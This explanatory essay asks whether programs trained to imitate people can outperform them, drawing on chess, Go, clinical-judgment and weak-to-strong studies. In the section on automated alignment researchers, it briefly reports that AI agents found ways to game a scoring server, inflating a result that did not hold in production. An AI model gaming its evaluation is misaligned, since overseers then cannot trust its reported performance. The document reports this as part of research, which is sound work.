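At a temperature near 0, a program always plays the move its teachers chose most often, as in the earlier example of 100 weak players. Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, compare this to a majority vote, though the right move only needs more votes than any other move. If 30% of players find it and the other 70% are spread evenly over ten different moves, the program still plays it.

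The gain from majority voting builds up over a game. Suppose five positions decide a game, and in each of them 60% of players at some level find the right move. If their successes are independent, a single player gets all five right about 8% of the time, while the majority vote gets all five right every time. A program can therefore beat all the players it learned from using only moves they could have found themselves.

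Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect copy at temperature 1 can't beat its best teacher. They then proved that the copy beats its best teacher at every low enough temperature if and only if a copy that always takes the most likely answer does (Proposition 2). Propositions 3 and 4 each describe a case in which always taking the most likely answer beats the best teacher.

Proposition 3 concerns a single teacher who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. Say there are ten possible moves and the teacher picks at random 40% of the time. One random pick in ten is right, so the teacher plays the right move 60% + 4% = 64% of the time and each of the nine wrong moves 4% of the time. A perfect copy of the teacher at temperature 1 is also right 64% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it is right 97% of the time, and if it always takes the most likely move it is always right.

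This works for any teacher who is even slightly better than random. Suppose a teacher has ten moves to choose from, picks at random 99% of the time, and plays the right move the other 1%. The teacher then plays the right move 10.9% of the time and each wrong move 9.9%, so the most likely move is still the right one. But a learner would need thousands of examples of the same position to detect such a small difference, and the proposition assumes it has infinitely many.

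Proposition 4 concerns several teachers, each always right in one area and guessing at random everywhere else. With two teachers and ten possible answers, each teacher scores 100% on one half of an evenly mixed test and 10% on the other, averaging 55%. If both answer questions from both areas equally often, 55% of the answers to any question are right, and each wrong answer makes up 5%. A copy that takes the most likely answer therefore scores 100%. Here the teachers don't have to keep to their own areas, because the low temperature filters out their random answers.

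Both results require the teachers' wrong answers to differ from one another, because a vote can't remove a mistake that most teachers share. Abreu and colleagues state this condition as uncorrelated errors. How much a pure imitator can improve by removing errors therefore depends on how many of people's mistakes are shared.

### Three chess programs with weak teachers

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million weights on games from a collection of about a billion played on Lichess from January to October 2023. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, 100 at each of three weakened levels, and lost any game in which it failed to make a legal move in five tries.

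At a temperature of 0.001, the programs with teachers capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The program with teachers capped at 1500 did not surpass them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that the mean rating on Lichess was 1525 at the time and that only 5% of players were below 1000. So removing errors raised a program that imitated some of the site's weakest players to about the site's average rating.

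The ratings are imprecise. Zhang and colleagues placed Stockfish's three levels on the Lichess scale by having them play several hundred games against Maia bots, which also imitate humans, and got 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of 45 to 59 points. By the Elo formula, a program rated 1450 would score about 36% against the weakest level, 9% against the middle one and 2% against the strongest, so most of the information about its rating comes from the 100 games against the weakest level. The paper puts the program with the weakest teachers at around 1500 in one place and around 1450 in another. These uncertainties are much too small to account for a gain of 450 points or more, and probably too small to account for the 200-point gain of the program capped at 1300.

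To find out where the gain came from, the researchers took 100 games that the program with the weakest teachers had played at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish's lowest level. For each move the program made, they sampled 100 moves from it at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised the average chance from 37.8% to 39.95%. Most of the gain came from a small share of the positions, some of which improved by more than 5 percentage points. Weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the low temperature acts like a majority vote that removes the blunder and leaves the rest of the game much the same.

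The program still made many errors at low temperature. Its move matched Stockfish's top choice 22.6% of the time at temperature 1 and 29.6% at 0.001, and about a third of its low-temperature moves were outside Stockfish's top five. Zhang and colleagues also tested language models of up to 7 billion weights on questions about Wikipedia passages, and a lower temperature again improved the answers. This shows that the models can do better than their own random samples, but not that they can do better than the people whose text they learned from.

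Zhang and colleagues attribute the third program's failure to get ahead to less variety in the human moves it copied. In positions that occur often enough to compare, players below 1500 vary less in their moves than players below 1300, who vary less than players below 1000. On this account, a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The evidence is thin because it comes from three programs and a measure that mostly covers openings and endgames. After about move 16, nearly every position in the data is unique, so few can be compared.

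Another possibility is that networks of this size, playing from a text record without seeing the board, can't play much above 1500 no matter whose games they learn from. None of the three programs did, and the experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from the researchers' own.

### Nine levels of Maia

Maia, the predecessor of Maia-2 and Maia-3, provides a check with a different network, which takes the board position and each side's last six moves as input. Maia consists of nine separate networks, one for each 100-point band of Lichess ratings from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Each learned from 12 million games in which both players were in its band. A Maia network plays the move it assigns the highest probability, without search, which is equivalent to using temperature 0.

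Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, wrote that each Maia plays above the level it was trained on. Their explanation is that playing Maia 1100 is like playing a committee of players rated 1100, who average out one another's idiosyncratic mistakes. Three of the networks have played people on Lichess ever since, as the bots maia1, maia5 and maia9, so their ratings can be used to check the claim. Lichess keeps separate ratings for fast games (blitz) and slower ones (rapid and classical). The table gives the bots' ratings in May and June 2024, from the site and their profile pages, Lichess' *Maia Chess 1100*, *Maia Chess 1500* and *Maia Chess 1900*.

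| Program | Ratings of its teachers | Blitz | Rapid | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100–1199 | 1459 | 1510 | 1578 |
| maia5 | 1500–1599 | 1498 | about 1700 | 1637 |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | 1644 | 1782 | |

Maia1 is clearly stronger than the players it was trained to copy, with a rating 260 to 380 points above the best of them. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, reported a blitz rating of 1487 for it two years earlier, so its lead is stable. Maia5 has almost no such lead. Its blitz rating is level with the bottom of the rating band it was trained on, though its Lichess rapid rating is about 100 points above the top. Maia9, which copied the strongest players, is weaker than they are. Its Lichess blitz rating was more than 250 points below the weakest of them in June 2024 and was still only 1686 in April 2026.

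Programs trained on players 800 points apart thus differed by only 185 points in blitz. The gain disappears at around 1500 to 1700, close to where Zhang and colleagues' third program stopped gaining, although they used a different kind of network and measured strength differently.

Some of the shortfall at the top may have causes other than imitation. People choose whether to play a bot, and those who play it repeatedly can learn its habits. The bands also mix ratings from fast and slow games, since the players Maia learned from played both. But these complications apply to all three bots, so they can't easily explain why one is well above the players it learned from and another well below.

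### Mistakes that most players share

*Introducing Maia* (Maia Chess, 2020) reports that players at each level make characteristic mistakes, which a network can learn to predict. This surprised the team, which had expected that weak play might be good moves mixed with random blunders. If it had been, real players would have been much like the noisy teacher of Proposition 3, and a single vote would have corrected them all. Even when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move about a quarter of the time. Its prediction is always the move it gives the highest probability, so a vote would repeat those blunders.

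In one of the team's examples, White can attack the queen with a tempting pawn move that throws away most of a large advantage. The networks trained on players rated 1100 to 1400 all choose this move, while those trained on players rated 1500 and above choose the correct capture. If the most common move among players at each rating matches their network's choice, a vote among players rated 1400 would always select the pawn move, although some of them would have avoided it, and a vote among players rated 1500 never would.

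Of the nine networks, those trained on players rated 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in 65% of positions. A deep Stockfish search chose the same move as the 1100 network in 42% of positions and the 1900 network in 46%. Voting brings the two levels close together, probably because players rated 1100 and 1900 mostly agree on which move looks natural but differ in how often they fail to play it. The networks also tend to be most accurate at predicting players rated somewhat above those they were trained on. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the 1100 network was most accurate for players in the 1200s and the 1500 network for players in the 1700s. This would be expected if a vote plays like a slightly better player, though stronger players are also easier to predict in general.

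Some mistakes have causes that a program can take into account. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a network whose input includes the time left on the clock. It predicts human moves better than Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when the player has almost no time left. Shuffling the clock information removed 4.3 of those 4.92 points. Some human errors that look random are therefore due to haste. A program that has learned how time pressure affects moves could imitate people with plenty of time, which might remove errors that a vote would keep.

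Another way to remove mistakes is to train a network that takes a player's rating as an input, then set the rating higher. Maia-2, one such network, represents much the same facts about the board whichever level it imitates. Jiao and colleagues found that simple classifiers reading its internal state could identify 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96% accuracy at every level. But setting a higher rating relies on the moves of strong players and doesn't produce better play than theirs.

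Maia-3 represents a rating as a point on a line between two learned extremes, 0 and 5000, so a user could in principle request a rating higher than any human has. No human games show how a player rated 4000 would move, so the network would have to extrapolate from how play changes as ratings rise. Monroe and colleagues evaluated how well Maia-3 predicts people's moves, not how well it plays, so it is unknown whether that extrapolation works.

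### What copying misses

Good players also calculate, working out a sequence of moves and replies before choosing, but the game record shows only the move they chose. A program that picks the most natural-looking move has to do without this calculation or find a substitute for it.

Klein, who describes himself as a weak player, beat maia1 in a blitz game and published the moves. He found much of its play realistic for an amateur, but near the end it took a pawn and missed a very basic checkmate threat that he thought most human amateurs would have seen. Maia1 was rated well above the players it was trained to copy, even though it made a mistake that many of them would have avoided, so it must have gained more by playing consistently elsewhere.

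Adding search can strengthen a program trained on human moves, but it can also make the program worse at copying people. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave the chess program Maia a small search of ten trial continuations, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports better results from a search that stays close to what the imitator would have played. This search improved both strength and prediction in chess, using the same Maia networks, and in Go, using a network trained on professional games. With some settings, the program won more than 90% of its games and still predicted human moves better than the network without search. Prediction improved more when a network was predicting players stronger than those it had learned from, which suggests that stronger players' choices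 depend more on calculation.

This would explain why maia1 is stronger than the players it copies while maia9 is weaker than its own. Players rated 1100 lose games mainly through blunders, and a vote among their moves removes many of these. Players rated 1900 blunder less, and more of their strength comes from calculation that the program doesn't do.

However, a network can play well without search. Monroe and colleagues trained a network on Leela's games, and it rated 2374 in a tournament, playing without search. That was 75 points above a network from earlier work that they describe as reaching grandmaster strength. (These ratings are on a different scale from those on Lichess.) Letting it look one move ahead, by comparing the positions after each legal move, added another 92 points. A single pass through a network can therefore produce very strong moves if the teacher is strong and consistent.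 The human moves themselves must be at least part of what limits a network that imitates human players, because they come from many people who calculate differently and often make mistakes.

### The same test in Go

The Go program KataGo has a network trained only on human games, separate from the one it uses to play at superhuman strength. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes it as predicting human moves across all ranks and time periods. The user specifies a rank. Amateur ranks run from about 20 kyu for near-beginners to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan for the strongest.

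Hsueh and Ikeda measured the human-imitating network's strength at three ranks. They couldn't arrange enough games against people, so they used older Go programs whose ranks are well known, with 200 games per pairing. One version of the network always played its most likely move, and the other sampled from its unmodified probabilities. The last column gives the difference in Elo rating implied by the two scores.

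| Opponent, and the rank requested from the network | Wins playing the likeliest move | Wins sampling at temperature 1 | Difference between the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go, 8 kyu | 82.5% | 28% | about 430 points |
| Pachi, 3 kyu | 97.5% | 38.5% | about 720 points |
| Pachi, 2 dan | 96% | 24.5% | about 750 points |

The opponents' ranks may not exactly match the ranks in the network's training data. A mismatch would shift both columns of wins in the same direction and leave the difference between the versions about the same. So even if a mismatch explains some of the apparent lead over the teachers, the choice of temperature still makes a difference of several hundred points.

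A perfect copy would win half its games when sampling moves, but this one won far fewer. Hsueh and Ikeda suggest two reasons. The network may not have learned the human frequencies well, and a game has so many positions that one terrible move, sampled by bad luck, can lose it. Critics of imitation worry about this compounding error, and here it does make the copy weaker than the people it copies. The version that played the most likely move made up that loss several times over.

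At some intermediate temperatures, the network played at about the requested rank. At about 0.83 it won 51% of games against GNU Go and 48% against the 2-dan version of Pachi, and at 0.95 it won 49% against the 3-kyu version. At 0.5 it won between 67% and 79%. People, especially weaker players, tend to answer near their opponent's last move, but the network played much farther away, so these tests also included a correction. The correction raised the share of human moves the network predicted at every rank, by as much as 6.8 percentage points. But when the network always played its likeliest move, the correction cut its wins against the 2-dan opponent from 96% to 84%, so part of its strength had come from failing to copy this human habit.

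Unlike in chess, the gain didn't shrink as the teachers got better, at least up to 2 dan. One reason may be that 2 dan is still far from the top of Go, and the gain might shrink among professionals. Another may be that the network receives information beyond the position itself, about ladders, which are long forced capturing sequences, and about how close each group of stones is to capture. This gives it the results of some calculations that a human player would have to do.

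### Copying the strongest players

Programs trained to copy the best players matter most for whether imitation has a limit, since beating those players would mean beating everyone. Most of the evidence on these programs is about how well they predict the players' moves, and it leaves open whether any program could beat the players it copied.

Carlson (2026) reports in *Matilda* that Maia-3 predicts human moves less reliably at the highest ratings. Matilda takes the 16 moves Maia-3 considers most likely, adds an engine's evaluation of each, and learns to predict which one the human chose. For blitz games by players rated 3000 and above, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1%. Matilda's loss was lower than Maia-3's by about 4% for players in the 2800s, 12% in the 2900s, and 22% above 3000. The improvement was largest in positions where the move Maia-3 ranks first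 fails to a tactic and the human player avoided it. Carlson found the same pattern in Go.

The comparison is weaker evidence about players rated below 2800. Carlson ran the engine on every position from players above that rating, but only on the slower games of players below it, which are a small part of the data. The small gains below 2800 may be due to missing engine scores rather than a smaller role for calculation. The result above 3000 is based on 105 players.

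Carlson connects the result to an old debate in psychology about chess expertise. Adriaan de Groot found that masters calculate little more than weaker players, and William Chase and Herbert Simon attributed the masters' advantage to recognizing which moves deserve attention. If they were right, a program that copies moves without calculating could reproduce most of what a master does. Maia-3's 60% shows that recognition achieves a lot even at the highest level of play. The six points that the engine adds are a small share of all moves, but they include the positions where a natural-looking move loses, which are most likely to decide a game between strong players.

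Carlson also found that high-rated accounts on Lichess are often not human, which affects any attempt to imitate elite players. Before Carlson removed them, engine accounts and accounts that the site had flagged for breaking its rules supplied between 76% and 98% of the positions from players rated 3000 and above. A program trained on the raw games would mostly be copying engines, so even if it played better than any human, that would be no evidence about imitating people. The problem was almost absent among club players, so it doesn't affect the results for Maia or for Zhang and colleagues' programs.

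In Go, the influence of machines is harder to filter out because people have learned from them. KataGo's human-imitating network has separate settings for amateurs before and after openings in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, became popular. Hsueh and Ikeda blended this network's predictions with those of KataGo's self-taught network and tested the blend on professional games. Blending raised the share of moves predicted correctly by 1.3 percentage points for games from 2012 and by 2.0 points for games from 2022. The larger gain in 2022 may mean that professionals had begun imitating machines, although the difference is small and other changes in play could account for it.

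A cleaner test would train a network only on games played before strong programs existed, have it always play the likeliest move, and match it against strong professionals. This would show how well a program can play by learning from human games alone. KataGo's network can imitate professionals of any year from 1800 to 2023, but setting it to 2012 would not be enough because its weights also hold what it learned from later games. Maia-2 similarly retains what it learned from strong players when it imitates a weak one.

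## Models trained on human judgments and labels

Psychologists built models that imitated human judgment decades before anyone trained a chess program on human moves. They asked an expert to judge a few hundred cases, found the formula that best reproduced those judgments, and checked whether the formula or the expert was more accurate.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, did this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on the patients' results on a personality test, the MMPI. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, which Goldberg used as the correct answer.

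### A formula that copies a clinician

The test gives each patient 11 scores. For each psychologist, Goldberg made a formula that multiplied each score by a weight and added up the results. He chose the weights that brought the totals as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to choose them, so each formula was based only on the psychologist it copied. He then compared the ratings and the formulas' results with the diagnoses. He measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

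| | Psychologists' ratings | Formulas copying the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | .14 | .16 |
| Average of the 29 | .28 | .31 |
| Most accurate | .39 | .43 |
| All 29 ratings averaged into one | .35 | .33 |

Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they copied, though the lead was small. When Goldberg set the weights using the psychologist's ratings of only a tenth of the patients, the formula was still more accurate than the psychologist on the other nine-tenths in 72% of comparisons.

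Goldberg's explanation is that a psychologist has a rule but applies it unevenly, because of boredom, fatigue or distraction. The formula keeps the rule and applies it the same way every time. It also loses something, since a psychologist may notice patterns that a weighted sum can't express. An equation from earlier research on judgment separates the two effects. A judge's accuracy is

$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

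and the accuracy of the formula copying that judge is G × Rₑ. Here Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum, and G is how closely the judge's formula agrees with it. Rₛ measures how closely the judge follows the formula, and C measures whether the judge's departures from it contain any useful information.

For Goldberg's psychologists, the averages were G = .68, Rₑ = .46, Rₛ = .77 and C = .08. The formula's accuracy is therefore .68 × .46 = .31. The psychologists followed their own formulas imperfectly, which lowers this to .31 × .77 = .24, and the useful part of their departures adds back about .05. Replacing the psychologists with their formulas therefore lost about .05 from their insight and gained .07 from consistency.

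Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings cancels out most of their inconsistencies, which raises Rₛ to .89, and C rises to .13. A formula that copies this average therefore gains only about .04 in accuracy from consistency and loses about .05, and the average was slightly more accurate than the formula. Chess programs that copy strong players face a similar problem, because strong players make fewer careless errors for a program to remove and have more skill that it can fail to copy.

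The formula for the averaged ratings is the closest thing Goldberg tested to a modern system trained on many people at once. It was more accurate than the average psychologist, but less accurate than the group's averaged rating or the best individual. One of the 29 separate formulas, with an accuracy of .43, beat the best psychologist, though it copied someone whose own accuracy was only .36. But Goldberg could identify that formula only by looking at the diagnoses, and he found no reliable way to pick the best person to copy without them.

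### How much of the skill is in the weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reported Goldberg's result alongside four others. In three of them, people used information such as test scores and college grades to predict how well psychology graduate students would do. In the fourth, people estimated the value of ellipses, which the experimenters had set by a rule based on size, shape and shade. Dawes also tested formulas that were not modeled on human judges, some with random weights and others with equal weights. In both kinds, he fixed only the direction of each variable, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favor.

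| What people predicted | Judges | Formulas copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
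| Value of an ellipse | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | |

The copies beat the judges in every row. But random weights beat the copies in three rows and came within .01 of them in a fourth, so the judges' weights added little. Most of the gain came from applying some sensible formula consistently. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. A copy of the expert keeps this useful knowledge, but so does a simple sum of the variables the expert lists as relevant.

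Fitting the weights to outcomes gave better results than copying the judges in all four table rows with a figure. But equal weights did better still on the student data, which covered only 90 students for grades and 111 for faculty ratings. Dawes advised having at least 15 or 20 cases per variable before trusting fitted weights. Goldberg's data had 78 patients per variable, and weights fitted to outcomes were easily the best there. So outcomes are better training data than human judgments when there are enough cases.

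Dawes knew of one published exception, a study by Robert Libby in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers predicted correctly for 74% of the firms, and the formulas that copied them for 72%. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios, some of which had extreme values, and reanalyzed the data, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they copied. Dawes added that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

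Later research supports a modest version of the finding. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 judgment tasks. "Bootstrapping" in this field means replacing a judge with a formula that copies the judge. The formulas outperformed the judges in 42 of the tasks, with an average gain in correlation of .07. The gain was .12 over novices but only .03 over experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. In a study of weather forecasters, the formulas did no better than the forecasters on any of four tasks.

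Correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the average gain to .23, and with that correction experts appeared to benefit more than novices. Kaufmann and Wittmann prefer the corrected figure, but they note that it comes from a smaller set of tasks and isn't directly comparable with the uncorrected one. Because the two analyses differ on who benefits most, the safest conclusion is that a copy usually does slightly better than its expert.

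### Mistakes that survive copying

A formula that imitates a judge removes the judge's inconsistency but keeps any mistaken beliefs, much as a vote among chess players keeps the blunders that most of them share. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's warning that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a program that simulates them will also give that information the wrong weight.

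In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the basic test with 1,440 Americans, who estimated the average high temperature in each month of the year for three cities. Replacing each person's 12 estimates for a city with a smooth curve fitted to them reduced the average error of 16.1°F by 0.75°. A second group could look up a large American city's temperatures before answering, and the same method reduced their average error of 12.7° by 0.63°. The gain was largest for cities in the Southern Hemisphere, with no clear gain for cities in the United States.

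Fitting a smooth curve to someone's temperature guesses can correct erratic ones, such as 60° for April, 52° for May and 70° for June, but not the belief that July is hot in Sydney. That belief already gives a smooth curve, with its peak in the wrong half of the year. Averaging neighboring months worked about as well as the curve, so almost any smoothing will do for erratic guesses. Correcting the belief about Sydney requires a thermometer there or somebody who knows the city's climate.

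### Labels from experts and labels from outcomes

Dawes describes a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors scored features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their feature scores, with weights fitted to the survival times, did predict survival. A formula fitted to the doctors' ratings instead would not have helped. For Einhorn's 193 cases, Kaufmann and Wittmann list a gain of −.01 from replacing three pathologists with formulas that copied them.

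In all these studies, people had already turned each case into a few numbers. A neural network can start from a raw image, so it can learn features that experts never score. Knee X-rays show how much the choice of label can matter. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint, on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Many patients with low grades are in severe pain, and some with high grades have almost none. Researchers trained a network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 American patients, using each patient's own pain score for that knee as the label. They then tested it on 1,295 other patients.

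| | Radiologist's grade | Network trained on patients' pain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in pain accounted for | 10% | 16% |
| Share of the pain gap between Black patients and others accounted for | 9% | 43% |

Black patients reported pain 10.6 points worse than other patients, on a scale where the typical spread between patients is about 16 points. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologists' grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same network score. The X-rays therefore contained signs of pain that the standard grade left out, although the grades alone had seemed to suggest that most of the gap came from causes outside the knee, such as stress. Training a network to reproduce the grades would not have rewarded it for detecting those signs.

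The network's advantage also depended on whose pain it had learned from. When trained without Black patients, it explained about 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on racially mixed groups of the same size. Training on outcome labels therefore does not guarantee protection from bias when the data leave out the people concerned.

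The comparison was not entirely fair, because radiologists grade visible damage and do not try to predict pain. Both measures also leave most of the variation in pain unexplained, and the researchers could not say which features of the knee the network was using. The pain score is also a human report, but it comes from the person who feels the pain. It is like the verdict of the person who eats the cake in Silver and Sutton's example, while the radiologist's grade is like an expert's opinion of the recipe.

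Ratings of finished work fall between the two kinds of label. Cunningham cites a 2022 system trained on people's ratings of summaries. Other people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. As in the slogan example, the system could learn to write well from its raters' skill at judging. Cunningham cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming for the qualities the raters looked for, in which case the 70% partly reflects a difference in goals.

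### Students that know more than their teacher

The formulas in these studies used only the ratings and the scores. A large language model is trained on a great deal of text before it is trained on a particular task, so it may be able to detect when a label is wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested this in 2023, with a small model standing in for people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI researchers first trained the small model on a task with correct answers. They then used its imperfect answers as the only labels for further training of a much larger model. To see how well the larger model could do, they trained a second copy of it on correct answers.

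They measured success by the share of the gap recovered:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct answers}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on its answers is right 75% of the time, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers instead is right 90% of the time. The student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that imitated the teacher perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

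The students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, a model from the GPT-4 family with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, the share was near zero with the weakest teachers and above 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. It was only about 10% for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels, raised the share on language tasks to nearly 80% for the largest gap in size. On chess, training a chain of models of increasing size, each learning from the one before, also helped.

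The students did better partly because they copied their teachers imperfectly. Students with much weaker teachers often improved at first, then got worse as they learned to copy the teachers' errors. Larger students had more capacity to copy their teacher's mistakes but agreed with them less often than smaller students did.

This is good evidence that a system's latest teacher does not set its limit. It is weaker evidence about human teachers in general, because the student probably learned much of what it knew from text written by people. The researchers call this problem "pretraining leakage" and say that superhuman abilities might be harder to bring out, since no text would have shown them directly. They also warn that future models will know human behavior very well, and so may copy a human supervisor's errors more easily than these students copied a small model's.

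GPT-4 is long out of date, and later research has dealt mostly with why a student can beat its teacher and how to strengthen the effect. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives an explanation close to Goldberg's. It shows mathematically that a student is more likely to beat its teacher when it learns the teacher's average prediction without the variation around it. For one way of scoring errors, making the student larger can ensure this. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes simple image-recognition networks and finds that with plenty of data the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but that training for too long can undo some of the gain. This matches what the OpenAI researchers had observed.

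The student may not need greater capacity than its teacher to outperform it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher. It proposes that a limited number of labeled examples leaves the student without enough room to reproduce the teacher exactly.

Errors that follow a pattern remain the main difficulty. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students trained on weak labels still do worse than students trained on correct ones, and confidently wrong labels do much more damage when the new cases differ from the ones the teacher learned on. The paper proposes using the model's internal activity to judge which labels to trust. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies the related problem of training data that contain a misleading clue, such as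 a background that usually but not always goes with a certain kind of bird. It recommends a second round of training on the cases where the student is most confident.

The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving the best existing methods on two small open models from the Qwen family and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. The student saw only weak labels, but the agents could send their attempts to a server that scored them, so their search for a method used feedback on results. Anthropic also reported that the agents found unexpected ways to game the scoring. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain disappeared in production. The 97%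 is therefore best read as a result for those two models on that test.

### A model meant to make human mistakes

Unlike most of these systems, the language model Centaur is meant to reproduce people's choices. Its developers, who described it in *Nature* in 2025, used more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments to train and test it. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people whose data were not used in training better than psychologists' specialized models did. If most people misjudge a certain gamble, Centaur should misjudge it as well, so a version that chose better than people do would score worse on this test.

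Critics replied that predicting people's choices does not require thinking as they do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a test of short-term memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur repeated as many as 256. Training on human choices had evidently not removed the underlying language model's larger memory. This counts against Centaur as a model of the mind, but it also means a system can predict people's recorded choices very well without sharing one of their best-known limits.

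## Whether text prediction yields facts its authors did not know

The X-ray and biopsy studies could show where doctors' labels fell short because researchers could compare the labels with how much pain patients felt or how long they lived. Many tests of language models have no such independent measure. That makes it hard to settle the dispute between Sutton, who holds that these models learn what people would say, and Yudkowsky, who holds that predicting people's words well enough requires learning about the world they describe.

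### Why a test can miss it

SQuAD, a reading test that AI developers used for years, asks for the shortest passage in a paragraph that answers a question. At least three paid workers answered each question. The test's makers calculated a human score for the first version by marking one worker's answers against the other workers' answers. AI systems were also marked against workers' answers, so they earned points only by agreeing with the workers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best systems scored 8.3 points higher than people. But a system that read better than the workers would have lost points wherever the workers had misread.

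SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, has similar problems. Machines beat people on six of the tasks, but the people had answered only a sample of the questions, as few as 3% in one case. Workers on one task earned about $3.60 an hour. The answer key also contains errors. According to one passage, shower gel cleans hair about as well as shampoo, but the key lists washing your hair with it as bad.

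If 5 answers in a key of 100 are wrong, a system that is always right scores 95, while one that has learned the labellers' mistakes scores 100. Cunningham writes that a machine can outscore people on such a test if it is more consistent than they are, or if experts wrote the key and the people taking the test are amateurs. For some questions, no key is better than people's collective judgment. A sentence means what the average person takes it to mean, so it is hard to see how a machine could understand English better than English speakers do as a group.

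Whether a drug works does not depend on opinion, so a test on such facts could show that a system exceeds human ability. The test still has to avoid contamination. If its answers, or text that reveals them, are in the training data, a model can score well from memorized answers or clues.

The wording of the request matters too, as with Cunningham's two prompts about Venus, one a question and the other an unfinished record of an observation. The same model could answer that a dataset has no known pattern and then predict new data that follow one. Cunningham suggests asking the model for many predictions and looking for the pattern in them. Instruction tuning may get in the way because it trains a model to respond to questions, which elicit human beliefs. A poor score is also only a lower bound on a model's ability, as with GPT-4o's chess.

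### Picking out the real result

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test that avoids the wording problem by not asking the models anything. It uses 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases" throughout. The test-taker must pick the real abstract.

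A group of 171 neuroscientists, most of them doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or faculty, made their choices online. For the language models, the researchers computed the perplexity of each version, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token. They counted the version with the lower perplexity, meaning the one the model predicted better, as the model's choice.

The 15 models averaged 81.4% and the experts 63.4%; guessing would give 50%. Every model beat the average expert. Experts who rated their own knowledge of an item in the top fifth were right 66.2% of the time. Base models did slightly better than versions of the same models trained further for chat or instructions, so the result comes from imitation. When Luo and colleagues trained one base model further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, its score improved by 3%.

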